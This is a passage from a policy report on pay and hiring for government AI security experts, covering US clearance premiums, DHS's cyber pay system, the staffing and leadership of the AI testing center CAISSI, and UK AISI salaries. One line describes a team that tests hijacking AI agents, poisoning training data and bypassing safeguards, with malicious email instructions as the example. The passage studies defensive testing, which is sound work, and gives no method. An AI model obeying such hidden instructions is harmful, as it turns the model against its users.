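| Contractor with Top Secret | $131,000–$132,000 | $138,000–$139,000 |

On these assumptions, the contractor pays the highest salary, but the government job is worth slightly more in total. This ranking could easily change, because the pay differences come from different years and a contractor that matched the government's pension would offer clearly more in total.

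The difference would be much larger for other specialists. If the private lead were $20,000, as it was for cyber operators, the government salary would be about $105,000 and the total about $121,000, well below the contractor's offer. If the clearance premium were 25 percent, the contractor's salary would be $156,000. An experienced security assessor is probably more like these specialists than like the ordinary analyst.

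### Developed Vetting in the UK

Much less is known about how much Developed Vetting (DV) adds to pay in the UK. Official earnings statistics don't record whether a worker has a clearance. Job advertisements often give a salary or day rate for DV-cleared cyber staff, but these jobs also tend to require more experience and rarer skills, so the advertised pay, like the American averages, doesn't isolate the effect of the clearance.

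UK contractors with Developed Vetting (DV) clearance very probably earn a premium, because applicants need a sponsor and can wait many months. They also normally need to have lived in the UK for most of the previous ten years, which rules out many foreign specialists. There is no good reason to expect the premium to be the same percentage as in the US, because the British market is much smaller and a handful of large employers could have more influence over pay.

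### Why a clearance does not show expertise

A clearance means a government has judged that it can trust someone with secrets, based on matters such as debts, foreign contacts and past conduct. Officials don't test what the person knows about hacking. People with a Top Secret clearance also need a work-related reason to see any particular Top Secret file. Someone who has spent ten years buying satellites may hold TS/SCI and never have read a report on how a foreign intelligence service breaks into a network.

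The Army's rules for recruiting enlisted cyber specialists treat trust and ability separately. Candidates must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI, and must also score highly on two aptitude tests and then complete long training. Wenger and colleagues estimated that only 22 to 31 percent of new recruits would qualify, depending on the year, and that the test scores excluded far more recruits than the obvious obstacles to a clearance did. Even these tests measure aptitude for cyber work, not knowledge of state attackers, which recruits still have to learn.

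In the ClearanceJobs survey, only 8 percent of respondents worked in IT security. Many of them presumably maintain firewalls or check compliance with security rules, which gives little practice in judging whether a lab could withstand a state's best hackers. Relevant experience would include investigating intrusions by foreign services or planning operations against well-defended networks.

A regulator that recruits only people with clearances would therefore pay extra for a credential that is little evidence of the main skill it needs. It could instead hire for expertise and sponsor the clearance itself, but a new assessor would then be unable to read the secret evidence for about eight months. Once cleared, the assessor would also be worth more to contractors, so the regulator might have to pay the premium anyway to keep them.

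## The US Department of Homeland Security's special pay system for cyber staff

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can offer a cyber specialist a salary of up to $292,300, or $379,650 with special approval. Most federal civil servants can't earn more than $197,200. Congress gave DHS this authority in 2014, and the department used it to build the Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS), which opened in November 2021. Two and a half years later, 189 people worked under CTMS and the department still had nearly 2,000 cyber vacancies.

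### The ordinary pay scale

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each. Before an agency advertises a job, its personnel staff "classify" it by assigning it a grade based on its duties. The person hired gets that grade's pay, plus a locality percentage that is higher in expensive labor markets, and moves up the steps mainly by length of service. Salary and locality pay together can't exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. That limit is $197,200 in 2026, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026).

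The ceiling does not depend on what private employers pay for a skill. CareerBuilder's *Supervisory Information Technology Specialist (InfoSec)* (2026), a federal job posting, offers $167,560 to $197,200 for an information security supervisor at GS-15, the top grade. ICE's *Historian*, a posting for a GS-15 job in Washington at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, offers $169,279 to $197,200.

Each step adds about 3.3 percent of the grade's starting pay, so the tenth step in Washington would pay about $220,000 without a ceiling. A GS-15 employee there reaches the ceiling of $197,200 at the sixth step, normally after seven years, and the last four steps add no pay. Anthropic's security auditor would earn $320,000, not counting shares.

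The gap is unlikely to close soon. The 2026 raise was 1.0 percent, and locality percentages stayed at their 2025 levels (Kupor, *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*). President Trump has since proposed no raise in 2027 for most federal employees and 3.8 percent for law enforcement officers (Government Executive, *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers*, 2026). A freeze would probably also keep the ceiling at $197,200.

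### How CTMS hires

Some agencies, including several financial regulators, have their own pay scales. DHS has one for cyber staff only, under the rules in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS)* (2021). These rules exempt CTMS jobs from the laws on job classification and most of the laws on federal pay. DHS starts with the person and fits the job to that person's skills, an approach it calls "rank-in-person". When an employee leaves, the position is abolished.

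An applicant for a technical job goes through these stages, according to a job announcement that DHS kept open until July 2026:

1. Two online tests. One is a half-hour questionnaire about working preferences, and the other is a simulation of office situations that can take up to two hours. Neither requires any knowledge of cybersecurity.
2. A supervised technical test of up to two and a half hours at an assessment center, with realistic problems from the applicant's specialty.
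3. A check of the applicant's résumé. Those who pass enter a "talent pool" for a year, and managers in the participating parts of DHS can pick people from it.
4. An interview, a provisional offer that includes the pay, a background investigation, and then a final offer.

The pool saves applicants from having to reapply each time they miss out on a job. Dustin Goetz, the chief information officer at ICE, said in the HSDF podcast *Modernizing the ICE Mission* (2026) that the ordinary system requires this. But he also said the test covered everything from firewall ports to policy, and that ICE planned to narrow it after complaints that it was too broad.

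A broad test is a particular problem for a regulator that needs narrow specialists. An expert on tampering with AI chips, for example, may know little about firewalls. The rules do let DHS accept other evidence of skill, such as peer-reviewed research, patents or competition prizes, but this should help a well-known academic more than someone from an intelligence agency, whose best work is probably secret. Applicants must also meet US citizenship requirements, which rule out many of the foreign specialists at frontier labs.

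The posts in the July announcement included a "Lead Secure Software Assessor". Judging whether software is secure is only one part of judging a lab's defenses, but the post shows that DHS already uses CTMS to look for related skills.

### How CTMS sets pay

DHS sets each salary from the applicant's test results, career level and expected effect on the department's work, and can ignore what the person earned before. It can add a supplement in areas where cyber pay is high, and in Washington the supplement is 10 percent. Staff get no overtime pay and no raises based only on length of service.

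CTMS has two pay ceilings. The standard ceiling equals the Vice President's official pay, which is $292,300 in 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). A pay freeze for senior political officials limits what the Vice President receives but does not change the official rate, according to OPM's *Updated Guidance-Pay Freeze for Certain Senior Political Officials*. The extended ceiling is 150 percent of Level I of the Executive Schedule, or 1.5 × $253,100 = $379,650.

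| Salary ceiling | 2021 | 2026 | Who can earn that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $172,500 | $197,200 | Senior staff in areas with high locality pay |
| CTMS, standard | $255,800 | $292,300 | CTMS employees at the highest career levels |
| CTMS, extended | $332,100 | $379,650 | People whom the Secretary or a designated official approves by name |

The Secretary of Homeland Security, or an official acting for the Secretary, must approve by name anyone whose salary is above the standard ceiling. The employee must also accept a renewable appointment of up to three years. DHS can't make the job permanent while the salary stays above the ceiling.

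DHS can pay a new recruit a bonus of up to 20 percent of salary if they agree to stay for between six months and three years. It can pay existing staff up to 20 percent, or 50 percent with the Secretary's approval. But salary and cash bonuses together can't exceed a yearly limit, which for the highest-paid staff in the standard range is again the Vice President's pay. Someone on $280,000 could therefore receive only $12,300 of a 20 percent bonus worth $56,000. Anyone in the extended range already earns more than the limit, so they apparently can't receive a cash bonus. Student loan repayments and training don't count toward the limit.

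These ceilings are high enough to compete with defense contractors. If we again assume pension contributions of 15 percent, total compensation is about $336,000 at the standard ceiling and about $437,000 at the extended ceiling. IT managers with clearances reported average total compensation of $168,028 in the ClearanceJobs survey. Even the extended ceiling falls short of the $520,000 estimated earlier for a mid-level Anthropic engineer at the listing price, though it exceeds that engineer's salary.

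### Hires, targets and departures

DHS took seven years to turn the 2014 law into a working system. At the launch it announced about 1,500 vacancies and aimed to hire 150 people in 2022, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DHS Sees Thousands of Applications for New Cybersecurity Service*. The first hire took six months, and by April 2023 DHS had hired only 80 people. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) gives the original goal as 150 offers in the first fiscal year, which should have been easier to reach than 150 hires. The director of CISA, the department's cyber agency, told Congress that fitting the new system into the department had "been a real project".

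The fullest official account is *Testimony of Eric Hysen* (2024), in which the department's then chief information officer told a House committee that DHS had received nearly 25,000 applications. As of May 2024, it had made more than 345 initial offers and brought in 189 employees, or about one employee for every 130 applications.

Hysen called this "exponential growth", but the department hired fewer than five people a month through CTMS up to April 2023 and only a little more than eight a month over the following 13 months. At the faster rate, filling 2,000 vacancies would take about 20 years, even if nobody left. Hysen acknowledged that the launch had taken too long and that hiring had missed the department's "aggressive targets".

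The Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, later reached a similar conclusion. DHS had hired several hundred people through CTMS since 2021, against an estimate of 2,000, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*. The Inspector General blamed DHS's wider trouble in hiring technical staff on inconsistent practices across the department, lower pay than in the private sector and complicated clearance requirements.

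Many of the people hired were also too junior to assess a frontier lab. Over half of the 189 were at the entry or developmental level, which leaves fewer than 95 experienced specialists, managers and executives. Forty-six of the 189 had just finished an early-career honors program. A regulator that already has to judge defenses against state attackers can't wait ten years for junior staff to gain experience. Hiring them does make sense for a department that wants to train its own experts, which is how Hysen presented it.

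Hysen reported a two-year retention rate of 94 percent, compared with an average of 80 percent in the technology industry. This figure deserves little weight because hardly anyone could have completed two years by the time he testified in June 2024. The system launched in November 2021, and the first employee joined about six months later. The figure probably means that 94 percent of everyone hired so far was still there, many after only a few months. Hysen acknowledged that DHS needed more data over a longer period.

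It is difficult to tell how long a CTMS hire usually takes. The tests take only about four hours, but Hysen told the committee that security vetting sometimes determined how quickly people could start. Department-wide averages don't resolve this because, as GAO found, some parts of DHS start counting when they announce a job and others when applications arrive.

There is also little public information on actual salaries. DHS's *Cybersecurity Service Overview* gives typical starting pay based on averages, which don't show what the department pays its rarest experts. Hysen told Congress that a federal job "may not bridge" the pay gap with the private sector, but did not say how many employees earn more than the standard ceiling. Goetz, an executive under CTMS, said on the podcast that he earned "a little more" than an equivalent member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's ordinary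 corps of top managers. Without knowing how often the Secretary approves salaries in the extended range, outsiders can't tell whether the $379,650 ceiling has attracted anyone.

### ICE starts to use the system

ICE is a new user of CTMS, and DHS's *Resources* page lists it among the agencies that hire through the system. At an industry event in November 2025, Goetz said ICE's technology office intended to "exploit" CTMS further to bring in cyber and technology staff, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025). ICE had received a very large funding increase for the administration's deportation program. Goetz praised both the system's pay and the difficulty of its test.

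Goetz also said that his office had received more than 60,000 applications that year, and that AI had sorted a huge number of résumés in three or four days. He estimated that this saved at least two years of work. Faster sorting would also help CTMS, but only at the start of the process. It would not shorten background investigations, and a résumé is weak evidence that someone can judge whether a network would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

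ICE's interest makes the system more likely to survive. But CTMS exists to serve whatever cyber work DHS considers most important, and ICE and CISA can now recruit from the same pool. A team that assessed AI labs would have to compete with deportation work for the department's money and attention, and with private employers for staff.

### Retention payments at CISA

CISA also tried to retain staff on the ordinary pay scale by paying them extra. In 2015 it began a cyber incentive program for employees who might otherwise leave for better-paid jobs, and it spent more than $138 million on the program from fiscal 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 the Inspector General published an audit that found CISA did not "properly design, implement, comply with or manage" the program's requirements, according to The Record's *DHS inspector general*.

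The money was meant for people with scarce cyber skills. FEDmanager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA* reports that at least 240 ineligible employees in the mission support office received between $21,000 and $25,000 a year. CISA also made $1.4 million in back payments that the rules didn't permit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025). The trade publication MeriTalk quotes the Inspector General as explaining that CISA had widened eligibility without writing detailed procedures and that nobody managed the program centrally.

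CISA spent about $27.6 million a year on the program. If the average payment was $23,000, about 1,200 people received one each year, more than a third of the roughly 3,300 staff CISA had in January 2025. Paying 240 ineligible people for a full year would cost between $5 million and $6 million, about a fifth of the annual total.

The Inspector General wrote that the program had wasted taxpayers' money and risked driving away cyber talent. Geller reports in *CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives* that some CISA employees thought the audit lacked context and feared that the administration would use it to end a vital program. They have a point, because the audit is good evidence of bad management but doesn't show that retention payments fail to keep specialists. CISA had kept no proper records of who received what, so it could not easily have compared departures among people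 with and without the payments.

The sums would close the $20,000 gap that RAND found for mid-career cyber operators, but they would make little difference to someone with an offer from a frontier lab.

Retention payments also make CTMS less attractive to CISA's existing experts, who lose the payments if they switch. A GS-15 on $197,200 with a $25,000 payment earns $222,200, so a CTMS salary of $220,000 would be a pay cut. DHS can't move its own employees into CTMS without competition. They have to apply, pass the tests and start a new probation period, with no guarantee that they can return to their old jobs.

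The Inspector General made eight recommendations. CISA agreed with them and planned to finish the changes in 2026 (Smith, 2025, *DHS OIG*).

### Job cuts since 2025

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in June 2026, according to MeriTalk. The net loss of about 900 people, or 28 percent, is almost five times the number the whole department had hired through CTMS by May 2024. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget would cut nearly 900 more positions, leaving the agency at less than half its January 2025 size.

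In June 2026 DHS's secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that the department would rebuild CISA's workforce over about 12 months, possibly longer, once the Senate had confirmed a new director. This plan is hard to reconcile with the budget proposal, and a specialist considering a job at CISA can't know which will take effect.

CTMS employees had unusually weak job protection during the cuts. According to Federal News Network, their probation lasts three years, compared with one for most federal employees, and service in another federal job doesn't count toward it. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees across the government. CTMS had made its first hire in about May 2022, so all its employees were still on probation. It is unclear how many lost their jobs, but experts who had left permanent federal posts for higher salaries had given up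 a good deal of job security.

Shutdowns caused further losses. According to GovCIO's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*, a dispute over immigration enforcement closed DHS from February 14 to April 30, 2026, the longest shutdown on record, and Mullin told Congress that the department had lost about 8 percent of its workforce through the shutdowns. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that the past year's treatment of federal employees made it "very unlikely" that cyber professionals would want to join the government.

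Forno's view is one expert's prediction, and ICE's 60,000 applicants are a reason to doubt the broadest version of it. But people who can assess a frontier lab's security have more job options than most applicants, so they are probably more easily put off by the risk of dismissal.

### What the higher ceiling achieved

The higher pay ceiling probably accounts for a few dozen of the 189 hires at most. It matters only for people who would turn down $197,200 but accept a salary between that and $379,650. Most entry-level and developmental staff would earn less than $197,200 under any system, which rules out over half of the hires. Some of the experienced recruits would presumably have accepted $197,200 or less too.

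Delays after the tests seem to have been a bigger problem than the tests themselves or a shortage of applicants. In mid-2024 the talent pool held more than 1,000 people who had already passed the tests, and the department had about twice that many cyber vacancies. Some of those people may have had the wrong specialty, though, and only CISA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and Hysen's own office were hiring through CTMS at the time. The delays matter because test results expire after a year, and the strongest candidates are the most likely to take another job while they wait.

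The best argument for CTMS is that a few excellent people can justify a special pay system. Hysen described one employee who set up remote penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, across an enterprise in under nine months and cut the related costs by 70 percent. Another built a tool to unlock files that a new strain of ransomware had encrypted. A team that assessed about five frontier labs might need only 20 or 30 people of that quality, so CTMS could be adequate for this purpose even if it failed to fill 2,000 vacancies.

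Whether the system would be adequate depends on how fast DHS could hire a particular expert at, say, $350,000, and there is no public example of it doing so. The department also has little evidence about which of its measures work. GAO made 23 recommendations to DHS and four other departments, partly so that they would find out whether their efforts to solve cyber staffing problems were working.

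Only DHS can use CTMS. The government's AI testing center is part of the Commerce Department and follows separate pay and hiring rules, so it would need its own legal authority to copy the system.

### The Pentagon's Cyber Excepted Service

The Defense Department received a similar power in 2015, a year after DHS, and used it less ambitiously. Its Cyber Excepted Service kept grades and steps much like the General Schedule's and let existing employees convert to it. DHS, by contrast, designed new tests, career levels and salary ranges from scratch.

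According to Federal News Network, the Pentagon used direct-hire powers, which let an agency skip parts of the normal competition, to hire 4,200 people between 2019 and April 2021. That is at least 150 a month, compared with about six a month for CTMS up to May 2024. The raw numbers exaggerate the difference because the Pentagon is a much larger employer, but it had hired thousands of people this way before DHS hired anyone through CTMS.

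Faster hiring did not fix pay for the rarest skills. RAND found the $20,000 pay gap for cyber operators in its study of this service.

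## Pay and staffing at the US government's AI testing center

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as it is now called, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In February 2026 it advertised technical jobs at $121,785 to $197,200 a year, but by the end of September none of its teams was hiring. Its salaries stop at the ordinary federal ceiling because it can't use the Department of Homeland Security's special pay system. Funding and political problems have limited its hiring at least as much as the ceiling has.

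### The February hiring round

The advertisement, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), ran from February 3 to February 23. The recruit would test American and foreign models, build the testing software and brief officials on the results. A similar post in December 2025 offered $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The 2026 range was 1 percent higher, matching the general rise in federal pay.

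The top salary is about 62 percent of the $320,000 that Anthropic advertised for a security auditor. Pension contributions, again assumed to be 15 percent of salary, bring it to about $227,000 a year, compared with the $520,000 estimated earlier for a mid-level Anthropic engineer at the listing price. The December notice gave a single salary range for CAISI's two offices, in Washington and San Francisco. Federal locality pay is higher in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, so staff there reach the ceiling sooner.

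NIST filled these posts under "direct-hire authority", which an agency can use when it faces a severe shortage of candidates. Managers don't have to score and rank the applicants, and veterans get no preference. Anyone who meets the minimum qualifications goes straight to the hiring official. This is much simpler than the tests and talent pool at Homeland Security. But Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood point out in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the authority makes it easier to select candidates and does little to attract them.

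The jobs are also less secure than a typical federal job. NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition, and recruits might have to serve a one-year trial period. The job ends automatically after the trial unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest".

Another CAISI job advertisement was closer to a security assessor's work. NIST wanted a specialist in offensive cyber operations to connect its tests of AI models with the tactics of real adversaries. Candidates needed experience in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them or taking software apart to see how it works. They also needed a current TS/SCI clearance, because the job required immediate access to classified intelligence. This requirement saves the center from waiting many months for a new hire to be cleared, but it excludes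 any expert at a frontier lab who has never held a clearance.

The same post required a bachelor's degree in computer science, or a degree with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing. The Frontier Assessment job required only experience, not a degree. The difference probably comes from the federal job categories that NIST chose for the two posts. Some of the best people at breaking into networks taught themselves or learned in the military, but a former Army operator without a degree could not have applied for the post that required one.

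### How NIST's pay bands work

NIST merges the General Schedule's 15 grades into a few broad bands and ties raises to performance instead of length of service. CAISI's technical jobs are in the top two bands of the professional track, IV and V.

The advertisements for band IV require a year of experience at the level of GS-12 in the ordinary grades, and those for band V require a year at GS-14. Band IV therefore seems to cover roughly GS-13 and GS-14, while band V roughly corresponds to GS-15.

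The bands help most with starting pay. A manager can start an exceptional recruit near the top of the band, while a GS-15 employee in Washington normally needs seven years to reach the same ceiling.

It also leaves little reward for seniority. NIST's *Applied AI Technical Lead & Strategic Analyst (Information Technology Laboratory)* (2026), an advertisement for a band IV job elsewhere in the agency, lists a maximum salary of $187,093. Promotion to band V, which requires experience leading technical teams and projects, would raise that maximum by only about $10,000.

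### What the teams do

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on September 30, 2026, describes six teams:

- Agent Security tests whether outsiders can hijack AI agents, corrupt a model's training data or get around its safeguards.
- Applied Systems studies how models perform in real use, including their effect on productivity.
- Chem/Bio measures what models can do in chemistry and biology, and what that means for national security.
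- Cyber measures how well models can find vulnerabilities, write exploits and automate the work of hacking.
- Frontier Assessment compares the general abilities of American and foreign models and works with labs on tests before release.
- Partnerships manages agreements with labs and universities and writes voluntary guidelines.

None of these descriptions includes judging whether a lab could keep a state attacker away from its model weights. The Agent Security team works on attacks against a model in use, such as a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

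The center does have instructions to work on related problems. The White House's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, and Salvador and colleagues list two that bear directly on theft: helping developers protect themselves against malicious foreign and insider threats, and working with national security agencies on technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Some of this work may not be public, since the center works closely with intelligence agencies. But there is no sign on its careers page of a group that can inspect a lab's defenses.

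All six teams were marked "not hiring at this time". Nine months earlier, in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, NIST was inviting software engineers, cyber experts and biologists to get in touch. NIST does not explain the change, but a shortage of money, the lack of a permanent director and the White House's plans for the center could each account for it.

### Budget and headcount

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years.

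Salvador and colleagues put the center's staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees in March 2026. ABC News reports that people have left since then but not how many, so the current number may be lower. Most of the staff were computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning specialists who had worked at frontier AI companies, universities and startups.

The quality of the center's staff is the best evidence that low pay doesn't rule out good recruits. Transformer reports that the center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. A few people of that standing will evidently work for much less than a lab would pay them. It is harder to know whether experts in state hacking would do the same, since they may care less about AI safety and can choose among well-paid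 jobs at contractors.

A higher pay ceiling would not help much at the present budget. If the center had 25 employees and paid them all the current maximum salary, they would cost about $5.7 million a year with pension contributions. That is more than half of the center's $10 million annual allocation, before it buys any computing power. At Homeland Security's extended ceiling of $379,650, the same 25 people would cost $10.9 million, which exceeds the whole allocation. The center could afford two or three salaries at that level, but not a team of 20.

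### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but Burns lasted only four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked a replacement while Burns was still completing new-hire paperwork. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department was moving in a different direction.

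Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, and that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk". The government has not confirmed this explanation, but it fits the timing, and no one has publicly criticized Burns's ability.

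Burns's last job before the appointment was at Anthropic, and people who leave a lab normally lose their unvested shares. Other lab employees have probably noticed that a researcher can give up a lot of money for a government job and lose the job within a week.

The replacement was Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and named Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, as acting head. CyberScoop got no further details about why Fall had left. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, referred in a letter to the Commerce Secretary to reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. In early November Raman still held both jobs.

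### The White House takes a larger role

The White House became involved around the time Burns was removed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

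In June, administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause drew questions from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), and a letter from Khanna followed in August. Despite the pause, the center and UK AISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July.

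In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The center has 20 to 30 employees, so the three make up 10% to 15% of its staff. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

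Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy. Supporters of the change reply that officials closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money.

Events earlier in the year give some support to the second view. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government imposed export controls, but its results had little effect on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president settled the matter among themselves, and an independent center is not much use if they don't consult it.

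Even so, the critics have the stronger argument when it comes to security assessors. The order to stop publishing matters less to these specialists than to model testers, because a detailed account of a lab's weaknesses would have to stay secret anyway. They need confidence that their unwelcome findings will stand. If officials can suppress a finding about a company they favor, or demand a harsh one about a company they dislike, secrecy makes the interference harder to detect. The closer ties have also not brought the center a larger budget so far.

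### Ways to pay AI experts more

Salvador and colleagues made the most detailed proposals, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. They argue that pay caps, slow hiring and rules on selling shares make the government uncompetitive. They say federal pay scales top out at around $250,000. That figure leaves out Homeland Security's pay system but is about right for an agency like NIST.

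Agencies can offer some extra pay without a new law. They can give an employee an award of up to $10,000 a year and a bonus of up to 25 percent of salary. With approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the limits rise to $25,000 and 50 percent. Total pay can't exceed the top rate for senior political appointees, which is $253,100 in 2026. Someone at CAISSI on $197,200 could reach that limit without OPM's approval, through a 25 percent bonus of $49,300 and an award of $6,600. Total compensation, including pension contributions, would then be about $283,000. That would help CAISSI compete with offers from contractors, but it is small compared with an offer from a lab.

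OPM could also grant "critical position pay", which allows a higher salary for a post that an agency could not otherwise fill. The law requires the president's written approval for any such salary above $253,100. The center's director lost the job after four days, and a salary above that threshold would make an assessor's pay depend on the White House too.

Salvador and colleagues also want Congress to create a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" program, modeled on a power the Pentagon already has. An agency could hire up to 20 experts outside the normal procedures and pay them more than other staff in comparable jobs. The proposal doesn't include a salary figure. Security assessment might need a team of about 20.

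The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, is a larger program with a different purpose. It places cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years and drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Each agency pays its own fellows. Salvador and colleagues suggest that Congress provide $50 million to cover a third of the fellows' salaries. That is $50,000 per fellow, which implies an average salary of about $150,000.

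The Tech Force could supply CAISSI with software engineers, and Salvador and colleagues want the center to have preferential access to its fellows. But the Tech Force is a poor source of security assessors, because fellows without a clearance could spend much of their term waiting for one. An eight-month wait would use up a third of a two-year term or two-thirds of a one-year term.

A proposed Tech Force Reserve would let specialists work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. A specialist paid at the ordinary ceiling would earn about $98,000 for 130 days, on top of other income. Salvador and colleagues suggest trying this at the Pentagon, with $100 million for pay and clearances. The reserve would suit an experienced tester from a security firm that has no AI labs as clients, because an employee of one lab could hardly inspect that lab or its competitors.

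| Route | Likely maximum or average pay per year | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| NIST bands | $197,200 maximum | Already available |
| NIST bands with bonus and award | $253,100 maximum | Already available; OPM must approve the largest payments |
| Critical position pay | Above $253,100 | OPM's agreement and the president's written approval |
| Highly Qualified AI Experts | No figure proposed | A new law |
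| Tech Force | About $150,000 average | Salary money from the agency |
| Tech Force Reserve | About $98,000 for 130 days, plus private income | Funding and a decision to extend it beyond the Pentagon |

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can also temporarily borrow experts from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, and the two employers can share the cost. RAND runs several such research centers, so CAISI could in principle borrow some of the people who know RAND's security levels best. Under a separate Pentagon program, private companies lend staff to the department and keep paying them. Salvador and colleagues would extend that program to AI jobs across the government. This would close the pay gap, but an assessor on a lab's payroll would have a conflict of interest.

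### Bills to give the center a legal basis

No law establishes CAISSI, so an administration can reorganize or close it without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write the center's existing work into law and authorize $20 million a year. It also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the bill would let the center do roughly what it does now, a little better and on a slightly larger scale. Establishing the center in law might also help it recruit, since applicants would have less reason to fear that it will close.

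The Great American AI Act, the broader draft that would have the center license private auditors, would authorize $100 million, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Salvador and colleagues ask for $50 million to $100 million a year.

Neither $10 million nor $20 million in funding would raise what an individual specialist can earn unless Congress also changed the pay rules. The additional $10 million would pay for about 44 more people at NIST's current pay ceiling, or 23 at Homeland Security's extended ceiling. The larger group may be more useful for model testing, which takes many engineers, but 23 people who could otherwise have worked for a contractor would be the better choice for judging a lab's defenses against a state attacker.

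## Pay and hiring at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offers most of its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year by adding a large allowance to a fairly ordinary civil service salary. It has more than 100 technical staff, over three times CAISSI's entire workforce. It hired some of its specialists under an exemption from the civil service's rules on open competition. But none of its published teams or vacancies covers judging whether a lab could keep state attackers out.

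### Base salary and technical allowance

Each technical post at the AI Security Institute has a level, and each level has a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". According to the institute's *Careers* page, the allowance is part of an employee's normal pay, and staff can spend it as they like.

Technical staff at the AI Security Institute get a base salary close to what other civil servants earn, plus an allowance. A Level 4 engineer's base salary is £47,355, and the allowance adds at least £37,645. *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, the institute's 2026 advertisement for a pay specialist, offers £44,620 and no allowance. The technical posts are also outside the pay framework for the government's other digital and data specialists because, according to the institute, the work needs in-depth expertise in advanced AI.

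The salaries in the table come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 advertisement. The last column adds an employer pension contribution of 28.97 percent of the base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Salary and pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £76,500–£86,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £98,700–£108,700 |
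| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £122,900–£132,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £146,600–£156,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £166,600 |

The institute says that "most offers" fall in this range, so a few people may earn more.

Total salaries at Levels 5 and 6 have not risen since 2024, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute and advertised the same £105,000 to £135,000. Inflation has reduced what that pay can buy. The institute did change the split between base and allowance in 2026. In the older advertisements, such as the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher*, Level 7 consisted of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. By July the base was £5,835 higher and the allowance £5,835 lower. Monthly pay stayed the same, but the employer's pension contribution rose:

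- Old split: £68,770 × 28.97% = £19,923, for a total of £164,923.
- New split: £74,605 × 28.97% = £21,613, for a total of £166,613.

A Level 7 employee therefore gained about £1,700 a year in pension contributions.

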